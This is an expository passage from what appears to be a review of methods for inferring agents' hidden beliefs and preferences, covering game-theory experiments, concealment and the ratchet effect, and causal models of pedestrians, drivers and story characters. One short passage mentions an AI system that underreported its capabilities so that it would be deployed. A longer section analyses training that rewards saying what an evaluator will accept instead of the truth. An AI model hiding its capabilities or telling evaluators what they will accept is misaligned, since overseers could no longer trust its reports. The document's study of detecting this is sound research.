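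People do seem to change their actions for other reasons. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Xiong in which more than three quarters of subjects changed their actions between two *identical* ring games. Such changes are a serious problem for the lower orders, which require subjects to repeat their choices. They matter less for the fourth order, because someone choosing at random would have only a 1 in 6,561 chance of matching all eight choices it requires.

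### Limited ability or doubts about others?

A subject who shows second-order reasoning in a ring game may be unable to reason further, or may doubt that the other players will. In Gurney's causal graph of conflict, an agent first estimates its opponent's sophistication by projecting its own. The agent's sophistication and its estimate therefore tend to be correlated, and observing behaviour alone would do little to separate them.

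Chen and colleagues separated them by intervening on the estimate. They had students in Taiwan play ring games and guessing games against computers and against other students' recorded choices. They told the students that the computers would try to earn as much as possible and would expect everyone else to do the same. In position 2 of the ring games, 37 per cent made the fully rational pair of choices against computers, compared with 23 per cent against students. In the guessing games, the share who guessed 1 was 13 to 16 percentage points higher against computers.

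Some students had therefore been holding back because they had doubts about their opponents. Most still fell short in position 2 when they should no longer have had those doubts, presumably because they could not follow the argument or did not believe what the experimenters told them. Caution may also have played a part, since in position 1, 38 per cent chose the action with the best worst-case payoff in both games, even against computers.

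Chen and colleagues suggest that depth of reasoning may be a lasting trait. In their experiment, 38 per cent of students playing against computers had the same order of rationality in both kinds of game, only 6 points more than chance would produce. When students played against each other, the share was no better than chance. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) had warned that the order of rationality an experimenter finds may depend on the game. According to Chen and colleagues, that earlier experiment found a correlation of only 0.10 between people's levels in ring games and in a guessing game.

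In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) tried to use choices alone to separate limited reasoning ability from doubt about an opponent's rationality. They start from the idea that people can think carefully about an opponent without believing the opponent is rational. In their example, Player 1 might choose whichever action could give her a payoff of 6, because 6 is her lucky number. Player 2 has the same payoffs in two games, but Player 1's actions are labelled differently in each. Player 1's dominant action is a in the first game and d in the second, and her lucky-number action is c in the first and a in the second.

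Player 2's choices depend on what he thinks of her:

- If he thinks she has no method at all, he expects the same from her in both games and makes the same choice in both.
- If he is certain that she is rational, he chooses b and then a.
- If he thinks she is rational with probability 0.8 and follows her lucky number with probability 0.2, he chooses d and then a. In the first game, d earns him 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 15.2 on average, and b earns him 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 2 = 13.2.

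Someone who chooses d and then a is therefore reasoning about Player 1's method but is not certain that she is rational. Friedenberg and Kneeland extended this idea to four-player rings and tested 295 students. Of the 267 they could classify, 159 (60 per cent) reasoned further about other people's methods than about other people's rationality, so something other than ability must have stopped them from assuming everyone was rational. Their doubts also seem to have been sensible, because among students who reasoned to the fourth level about methods, those with such doubts could expect to earn £14.61, compared with £13.31 for those who assumed rationality throughout.

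The classification treats most changes of action as signs of deeper reasoning, but Lim and Xiong's subjects changed their actions for no apparent reason. To test whether the changes were only mistakes, Friedenberg and Kneeland gave some students a version with different payoffs for Player 1, chosen so that rational play stayed the same for everyone. If they were, Player 2's choices should have had the same distribution in both versions. But among students classed as reasoning about Player 1, 28 per cent chose c and then a in one version, compared with 1 per cent in the other. The same test could not rule out mistakes in the third and fourth positions. There is therefore good evidence that many people think about another player's method, but weaker evidence that half of them do so to the fourth level, as the classification implies.

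*Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* reaches a different conclusion. It adds games in which players move in sequence and acting at a given level takes an extra step of reasoning. More than half of the level-2 and level-3 subjects had reached the limit of their ability. In Friedenberg and Kneeland's data, 66 of the 91 students at the second or third order of rationality were not at their limit. The two studies use different samples and define ability differently. The sequential games test whether people can work out a chain of best responses, but someone might have views about what others think of each other without being able to do that calculation.

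Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide reasoning about other minds into two steps, choosing how deeply to model the other agent and then reasoning correctly at that depth. They argue that most tests of language models test only the second step, because a question such as "where does Anne think Sally will look?" reveals the depth required. When they asked GPT-4o what depth each question in two tests required, it was almost always right. A model that answers such questions well might still fail to consider another agent's beliefs when nobody prompts it to.

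### Two travellers who behave alike

Agents can also hide what they want. Suppose the bridge is always open and a traveller is making a trip today, with a 0.9 chance of having to make another later. Before tolls, crossing is worth 5 to a keen traveller and 2 to a casual one, and the long way is worth 0 to both. Today's toll is 3. The toll-keeper knows that 30 per cent of travellers are keen, sees what the traveller does today, and then sets the later toll to raise as much money as possible. Travellers take whichever option leaves them better off overall, and cross if the two are equal.

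A casual traveller will not pay 3, so a keen traveller who crosses today gains 5 − 3 = 2 but reveals that it is keen. The keeper will then charge it 5 next time, which leaves it no gain. If the keen traveller takes the long way today, the keeper still thinks it is keen with probability 0.3. A later toll of 2 would bring in 2 for certain, while a toll of 5 would bring in only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average, so the keeper charges 2. The keen traveller therefore expects to gain 0.9 × (5 − 2) = 2.7 by taking the long way today, which is more than the 2 it would gain by crossing.

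Both kinds of traveller take the long way today and pay 2 to cross later. Game theorists call this pooling. An observer cannot identify a traveller's type from data in this equilibrium, however many trips they record. One who forgot about the keeper would see that every traveller refused a toll of 3 and paid a toll of 2, and would conclude that crossing is worth between 2 and 3 to all of them. That range is too low for the keen travellers and includes values that are too high for the casual ones.

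Changing the stakes can make the types behave differently, which game theorists call separating.

| Today's toll | Chance of a later trip | Keen traveller's payoff from crossing today | Keen traveller's payoff from taking the long way today | Casual traveller's payoff from crossing today | Who crosses today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.7 | −1 | Nobody |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | Keen travellers |
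| 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 | −0.2 | Keen travellers |
| 1 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1 | Everyone |

In the last row, the types pool again because everyone crosses. Crossing therefore doesn't reveal which travellers are keen, and keen travellers still pay only 2 later. The types separate when today's toll is above 2 and below 5 − 3δ, where δ is the chance of a later trip. If a later trip is certain, no toll separates them, because a keen traveller identified by crossing would lose as much tomorrow as it gains over a casual one today.

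An experimenter could also promise that the keeper would never learn what the traveller did. Keen travellers who believed the promise would then cross at a toll of 3. Occasional mistakes would also help the observer. At the original stakes, crossing today leaves a keen traveller 0.7 worse off overall and a casual one 1 worse off, so keen travellers would probably make that mistake more often.

### Hiding from someone who draws conclusions

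Economists call the keen traveller's problem the ratchet effect. The usual example is a factory in a planned economy whose target rises whenever it produces more than the plan requires. Managers who know this hold back, so the planners never find out how much the factory could produce. The AI system in the evaluation game, which always reported low capabilities so that the human would deploy it, pooled for a similar reason.

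This affects the earlier method of inferring preferences from tolls and bonuses, which assumed that the traveller did not care what the observer learned. Wagner and colleagues describe an observer who makes this assumption as reasoning at depth 0. Such an observer infers what an agent wants or believes, but does not allow for the agent knowing about the observer. Inverse reinforcement learning usually works this way. A keen traveller can exploit a depth-0 observer by reasoning one step further.

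Hiding works less well against someone who suspects it. Suppose half of the travellers are keen, a later trip again has probability 0.9, and today's toll is 3. If every keen traveller hid, the keeper would charge everyone 5 later, so hiding would gain them nothing. If none of them hid, the keeper would charge 2 to anyone who had taken the long way, so hiding would pay. In equilibrium, two thirds of keen travellers hide, and the keeper later charges 2 to about 74 per cent of the travellers who took the long way and 5 to the rest. The keeper can tell that a traveller who crosses today is keen, but one who takes the long way still has a 40 per cent chance of being keen.

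Wagner and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Alon and others on "revealed and unrevealed preferences", which studies how deception and scepticism emerge between agents that model each other's minds. They use it to support the claim that deeper reasoning helps when agents compete. When agents cooperate, deeper reasoning may be wasted or even harmful, because an agent that looks too hard for hidden motives can see hostility where there is none.

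### Asking the agent

An observer could ask the agent what it believes. The lotteries described earlier give the agent a reason to reveal its beliefs, because its chance of a prize depends on its choice. Auctions can give bidders a similar reason to reveal their preferences. If the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, everyone does best to bid what the object is worth to them. But the auctioneer has to hand over the object, whereas Friedl and colleagues want an AI system that answers honestly even when it gets nothing for doing so. Training an AI system also shapes its goal, while auction design takes the bidder's goal as given.

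Rewarding correct answers encourages honesty when developers can check them, because a system that wants the reward does best to give the answer it thinks most likely. The problem is questions the developers cannot check. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an AI system learns to judge whether pieces of code work, and a human engineer grades its answers. The engineer is right about all the code in training but would miss some subtle bugs in other code. An honest system reports its own best guess, while an "evaluation simulator" reports what it expects the engineer to think.

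| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest system's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (in training) | Works | Works | Works |
| Has an obvious bug (in training) | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Has a subtle bug (not in training) | Works | Broken | Works |

Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both under all the conditions that occur in training. Here, saying what is true and saying what the engineer will accept are two such goals. The two systems behave the same way in training, although neither needs to be hiding anything.

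The main impossibility theorem follows in four steps.

1. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the two goals have the same best policies there.
2. Under some other conditions the evaluator does make mistakes, and the best policies differ.
3. Consider a system that predicts the evaluator as well as possible under all conditions. In training, it also does as well as possible at telling the truth.
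4. If training could produce any system that does this well, it could produce the evaluation simulator.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. Suppose the engineer misses a certain kind of bug four times in five, but the system can recognise it. When that bug is present, saying "broken" earns a reward one time in five and saying "works" earns one four times in five. Any system that maximises its reward will therefore say "works", even though it recognises the bug. This happens only when the mistakes are predictable enough that the system's best guess about the engineer's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineer instead got one answer in ten wrong at random, honest answers would still earn the most reward.

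This second result uses Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem to show that a capable system has an accurate model of the world, so it also depends on that theorem's conditions. Both results cover only questions about the values of variables that the system and its developers share. Causal questions would need a further definition of honesty.

### What training on behaviour leaves open

In short, the main theorem says that training on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, but this depends on the assumption that, as far as the developers know, training could produce either the honest system or the simulator. The assumption is plausible when feedback depends only on behaviour, because the two systems earn the same reward on every piece of training code. But a learning algorithm that favoured simpler programs might reliably produce honest systems, if honesty were simpler than predicting an engineer.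 The theorem would not apply to developers who knew this, but they could not learn it from training scores, which are the same for both systems. The theorem also does not indicate how often training would produce a simulator.

Developers could try to tell the two systems apart by planting subtle bugs that the engineer does not know about. A system that predicts the engineer's judgement would call this code sound and fail the test. But a system would pass if it predicted what the best-informed person checking its answers would accept, and it might still give false answers about bugs nobody knows about.

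Evidence from inside a system could help distinguish an honest system from a simulator. The honest system's answer depends on its estimate of whether the code works, while the simulator's depends on its prediction of the engineer's verdict. If researchers could find both quantities inside the system, they could change the estimate and hold the prediction fixed. The answer would then change in the honest system but not in the simulator. They would have to hold the prediction fixed because a simulator probably bases that prediction on its own estimate of the code. This experiment would work even on ordinary code, where the two systems normally give the same answers.

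Finding the two quantities may be difficult. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal workings, to provide feedback in training. They do not develop the idea, and they warn that a system's beliefs may not take a form that people can interpret. One approach is to look for an internal pattern that distinguishes code that works from code that doesn't. If researchers use only code that the engineer has judged accurately, the pattern they find could represent either whether the code works or whether the engineer thinks it does. To tell which, they would need some cases where the engineer is wrong and they know the right answer, such as the planted bugs.

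## How well do fitted models of hidden beliefs and desires work?

Researchers can check whether a fitted model has recovered an agent's beliefs only in cases where they already know those beliefs, and a simulation can supply thousands of such cases. Doering and colleagues built one to train and test a neural network that infers the beliefs and preferences of the simulated pedestrians described earlier.

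### A town where the researchers set the beliefs

The pedestrians' town has four places for each of six activities, such as eating, studying and exercising. Three structural functions make up the chain from preferences to path:

desire = h₁(preferences, U₁),

goal = h₂(desire, beliefs, U₂),

path = h₃(goal, U₃).

The random terms are independent. The second function picks one of the four places for the desired activity, leaving out any the pedestrian believes are closed. Suppose a pedestrian would normally choose the four eating places with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, but thinks the first is closed. The other three probabilities then become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The third function produces a route close to the shortest one.

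Since trips alone can't separate beliefs from preferences, Doering and colleagues trained the network with the true values of both as labels.

The training data cover 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians under eight patterns of belief. In one pattern the pedestrian thinks every place is open, and in the others it thinks three to five are closed. For each prediction, the network receives ten of the pedestrian's other trips, five recent ones, and the current path so far. From the other trips it estimates how much the pedestrian likes each place and whether the pedestrian thinks each place is open. Its last stage predicts the destination using only the current path and these estimates, which form a "bottleneck" because past trips can influence the prediction only through them. A researcher can therefore change one estimate and see how the prediction changes.

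The table shows how often several methods picked the right destination for pedestrians whose patterns of belief did not occur in training. Random guessing would be right 4 per cent of the time.

| Method | Half the path shown | Full path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Past visits only | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Network using the current path only | 25.8% | 42.5% |
| Network using the current path and past trips | 26.3% | 41.3% |
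| The same, also trained on belief and preference labels | 28.5% | 43.6% |
| The same labels, with the bottleneck | 34.4% | 51.9% |
| Informed Bayesian benchmark | 34.0% | 94.4% |

The Bayesian benchmark combines the pedestrian's past visits with the knowledge that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route. The last column shows results for full paths, which end at the destination, so a rule that named the last point would always be right. The benchmark has a huge lead there because the networks average over all the points, which reduces the last one's influence. With half the path shown, the destination is still uncertain, and the network with the bottleneck does about as well as the benchmark.

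Its lead over the network without a bottleneck is less certain than it looks in the table. In a separate comparison on the original belief patterns, Doering and colleagues trained each network from five random starting points. The network without the bottleneck averaged 25.3 per cent, and the one with it averaged 19.6 per cent. They conclude that the bottleneck is useful mainly because it lets researchers edit the estimates, which seems right.

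### Good predictions from poor estimates of belief

The network was much worse at recovering false beliefs than at predicting destinations. Doering and colleagues report an F1 score of 33.3 out of 100 for false beliefs. The score falls when the network marks a place as closed that the pedestrian doesn't think is closed, and when it misses a place the pedestrian does think is closed.

Marking every place as open would score zero, as Doering and colleagues point out, but marking every place as closed would score about 24 per cent, because the pedestrians think 13.5 per cent of places are closed. The network scored 39 per cent on test trips, so it has learned something about beliefs, but not very much. In a version of the town with more false beliefs, its score rose to 52 per cent, which Doering and colleagues take as a sign that false beliefs had mostly been too rare to learn from. However,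 marking every place as closed would score 46 per cent in that version, so the network's lead over this rule shrank from 15 points to less than 7.

Part of the difficulty is that a few trips provide little evidence about what someone believes. If a pedestrian goes to a certain café on a fifth of its trips, there is about a one in three chance that none of five recent trips were to that café.

Several results show that a model can predict well without recovering beliefs. During training, the F1 score peaked at 40.4 per cent, then fell to 33.3 per cent as the network specialised in predicting destinations. When Doering and colleagues removed the belief channel, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but removing the desire channel reduced it substantially. The Bayesian benchmark has no belief variable.

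Doering and colleagues explain that beliefs matter little for average accuracy because they rule out only a few places. This explanation is reasonable and probably applies wherever false beliefs are rare. But an observer may care most about the unusual trips on which a false belief changes where someone goes, and average accuracy is a poor guide to those.

They also edited the estimates directly, with half the path shown. In the first kind of edit, they replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with ones typical of another activity. The predicted probability of going somewhere for that activity rose by an average of 13 to 35 percentage points. The increase was statistically clear in 27 to 30 of the 30 possible replacements, depending on the test.

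In the second kind, they marked the pedestrian's actual destination as closed. In the simulation nobody sets out for a place they think is closed, so the probability of going there should have fallen to zero. It fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Once the analysis accounted for many trips coming from the same 15 pedestrians, only the drop for new pedestrians remained clear.

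Edits like these test whether the network uses its estimates in the intended way. Testing whether the network is right about the pedestrian also requires changing the pedestrian. Doering and colleagues gave the simulated pedestrian the same new beliefs or desires as in the edit and drew a new destination. The edited network's top-ranked destination matched the new one 9 to 22 per cent of the time for changes of desire and 6 to 9 per cent for changes of belief.

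### Agreement with human observers

Older models of this kind did not need training data, because researchers wrote the structural functions by hand. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to study how people interpret each other. Its method, Bayesian inverse planning, assumes that an agent is roughly rational and uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's beliefs and desires from its actions.

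In the best-known experiment, volunteers watch an animated character looking for lunch. There are two parking lots and three kinds of food truck, and the character can't see both lots at once. In one scene it sees a Korean truck but walks on to check the other lot. The volunteers then judge which food it prefers and which trucks it expected to find.

A simplified calculation shows how the model interprets this scene. Suppose the character prefers either Korean or Mexican food, and thinks a Mexican truck in the other lot is either likely or unlikely. The four combinations are equally probable at first. A character who prefers Mexican food and expects to find it walks on with probability 0.9, and any other character does so with probability 0.1. After seeing it walk on, the observer should give the first combination a probability of

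0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.75.

The probability that the character prefers Mexican food rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and so does the probability that it expected a Mexican truck. One short walk is informative about both belief and desire because the observer started with only four possibilities and assumed the character was fairly rational.

Researchers test such a model by comparing its answers with the volunteers' ratings. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* describes the model of Baker and colleagues as successful, at least in constrained settings with few possible beliefs and desires. That success is good evidence about how people attribute mental states, but it doesn't show that the attributions are correct, because the character follows a route that the experimenters chose in advance and so has no beliefs for the volunteers or the model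 to infer correctly.

Observers may also disagree about what someone believes or wants. The same review argues that observers' inferences depend on what kind of mind they think the other person has. For example, an observer who thinks somebody is forgetful might explain a second trip to the same parking lot differently from one who doesn't. A model's fit to the average rating could hide such differences.

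### Letting a program choose the variables

In the models so far, a person chose a fixed set of hidden variables. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose them separately for each question. It answers questions about what a character in a short story or video believes or wants.

1. The language model lists the observable facts and actions, and proposes a small set of mental variables.
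2. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and discards the unlikely ones.
3. It estimates the conditional probabilities that link the variables, and the program combines these by Bayes' rule.
4. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another variable or considers an earlier moment in the story.

The program chooses between sets of variables by their utility:

utility = −H − α × (number of mental variables),

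where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, and α is a small penalty for complexity.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to make a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model included only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believed, and gave a probability of 0.50 that she does. With an entropy of 0.693 and a penalty of 0.04, its utility was −0.733, just below the program's threshold of −0.693, so the program added her action and her goal. These additions support the correct answer, that she believes the roses are fresh, because someone who wants to make a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to start with roses she knows are damaged.

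On five sets of test questions, the program answered an average of 80.9 per cent correctly. GPT-4o, the language model it relied on, scored 63.4 per cent on its own. When people specified the variables, the program scored 82.7 per cent, only slightly higher than when it chose them automatically. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the program's advantage over the language model alone could be smaller with current ones.

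The utility formula gives higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. This is a problem when the evidence leaves a question open. For example, an observer who sees a traveller cross a bridge after a good report should remain unsure how much the traveller trusted the report. That uncertainty would prompt the program to add variables, and the language model's assumptions about people could then lead to a confident answer that the behaviour doesn't support. The test questions rarely reveal this problem because each has a single correct answer, chosen by the story's writers. Zhang and colleagues also report that the program sometimes misses a relevant variable or misjudges the probabilities of similar explanations.

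In *CausalMind*, Lejeune (2025) tried to train a model to learn separate causal variables from written descriptions of an agent's belief, desire and next action, and to update these variables after each new observation. Lejeune trained it on 200,000 artificial examples from a simulated kitchen, such as an agent that wants to cook a potato and sees one in its hand.

The model predicted the next action with an accuracy of 0.95, but the correct action was "Move Around" in about 90 per cent of the examples, and its accuracy on the rest was 0.36. It also usually failed to detect when the agent had achieved its goal. Lejeune found that the model's variables depended mostly on the previous action and very little on beliefs. The model had not learned to separate the intended variables, such as "belief" and "desire".

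### Motives on the motorway

Road traffic data show real behaviour, but not what the drivers are thinking. In *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*, Howard (2025) tried to find out which vehicles were responding to which others. In the thesis's final model, each vehicle has an SCM with a planner that chooses its target speed and lane. If one car brakes and then the car behind it brakes, the method tests whether the first action caused the second.

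1. Estimate what the second driver wanted, using weights for changing lane, keeping a safe distance, going faster, going slower and avoiding collisions.
2. Use these weights to plan the second car's action in the situation that actually occurred.
3. Simulate the same situation without the first car's braking, and plan again.
4. If the two plans differ enough, count the first action as a cause of the second.

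The first step infers a driver's motives from a single action. The program simulates other actions the driver could have taken and gives the highest rewards to those whose outcomes most resemble what happened. It then finds the weights on a short list of possible motives that best reproduce these rewards. This method starts close to the trivial explanation that people want to do exactly what they do. Restricting the motives to a short list makes the explanation more informative, but the results then depend heavily on having the right list.

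Howard tested the method on 115 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways. In each scene, one vehicle followed another closely, and Howard treated this pair as the only two vehicles that influenced each other. The F1 scores here measure how well each method found that link.

| Method | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.110 |
| Best standard method for finding causes in recorded data | 0.197 |
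| Earlier method using a fixed set of rewards | 0.420 |
| Final method, with estimated motives | 0.749 |
| Earlier method that considers only collisions | 0.837 |

Modelling drivers as decision-makers worked much better than looking for patterns in speed and acceleration. Estimating each driver's motives also worked much better than assuming the same rewards for everyone. But the best method used no estimated motives and relied mostly on whether the second vehicle would have crashed if either driver had acted differently. For drivers on a motorway, that information may be enough.

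The test checks only the links between vehicles, not the motives. Howard describes a junction scene in which the final method found a link that was probably real, even though its simulated driver left the road whether or not the other vehicle acted. The planner had no penalty for leaving the road. This scene would still count as a success in the F1 score.

### Leaving intentions out of the model

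Sometimes an observer cares more about what agents' actions do than about why the agents act. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) studies how a program can learn how an environment works from recordings of several agents. The agents' intentions are a hidden common cause of their actions, which can make it hard to tell whose action had which effect.

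Suppose a door opens only when Ann presses her button, but Ann and Bob have a shared plan and always press together. An observer can't tell from recordings whose button opens the door. Ghosh and colleagues solve this with a soft intervention, in which each agent sometimes takes a random action instead of its usual one, independently of the other agent. If each agent does this 20 per cent of the time, and the random action is equally likely to be pressing or not pressing, each presses with probability 0.9. Ann then presses alone on 9 per cent of occasions and Bob on another 9 per cent, so an observer can soon tell from the recordings that only Ann's button matters.

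Their main theorem gives the effect of Ann's action a₁ on the next state s′ as

P(s′ | do(a₁), H) = Σ P(s′ | a₁, a₂, H) P(a₂ | H),

where H is the recorded history, "do" marks an intervention, and the sum covers Bob's possible actions a₂. The program learns what happens after each combination of actions and then averages over what Bob is likely to do. Intentions don't appear in the formula because they affect the next state only through the actions. The formula would fail if Ann and Bob's plan also affected the door in some way that nobody recorded.

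Ghosh and colleagues trained 1,240 models on three simulated tasks, such as getting past each other in a narrow corridor. More randomness in the recorded actions cut the error in predicting what would happen when the agents behaved in unfamiliar ways, by a factor of up to about 100. It also made the causal graph easier to recover. But among models trained with the same amount of randomness, those with better graphs did not predict better. When the whole environment was observable, a model without a graph did just as well. The graph did help when part of the environment was hidden or its layout changed, though a wrong graph led to worse predictions than no graph.

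The method needs much more data as the number of agents grows, because the recordings must include enough combinations of independent actions. According to Ghosh and colleagues' error bound, if actions are random 20 per cent of the time, going from two agents to four would take about 25 times as much data for the same guarantee. Random actions could also be dangerous outside a simulation.

This approach avoids having to infer intentions, but only for questions about the environment. The program can predict what will happen after Ann presses her button only if its user specifies how Bob is likely to act.

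### Labels, judgements, predictions and interventions

These studies use very different checks, so their scores aren't comparable.

| Study | What is hidden | Main check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doering and colleagues | Beliefs and preferences | Labels, and interventions on the network and the pedestrian | Real people may not follow the simulated functions |
| Baker and colleagues | Beliefs, desires and perceptions | Human judgements | The human observers may be mistaken |
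| Zhang and colleagues | Mental variables chosen for each story | Answers written for the stories | Real behaviour may leave the answer open |
| Lejeune | Variables for belief, desire and action | Labels, and an examination of what the variables depend on | The artificial examples may have been too uniform |
| Howard | Drivers' motives | Links assumed when choosing the scenes | The links may be right and the motives wrong |
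| Ghosh and colleagues | Intentions, which the model leaves out | Predictions after changes in how the agents act | Intentions remain unknown |

Labels are the most direct check, but labels for beliefs and desires are reliable mainly when researchers have invented the agent. Predictions are easy to check on real people, but the pedestrian study shows that they can reveal little about beliefs. Even a successful intervention may provide evidence only about the model. The desire edits worked well as a test of the network, but the effects of the same changes on the pedestrian were much harder to predict.

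For real people, Doering and colleagues suggest using events such as a public announcement that a service has stopped. If somebody changes route only after the announcement, the change is evidence about what they believed before and after it. One person's route is noisy evidence, but researchers could combine data from many people. A mistaken announcement would be especially useful, because the service would still be running and only people's beliefs would have changed. A model that had recovered those beliefs should show this change in belief among people who heard the announcement, and predict that they will return to their old routes once they hear the correction.
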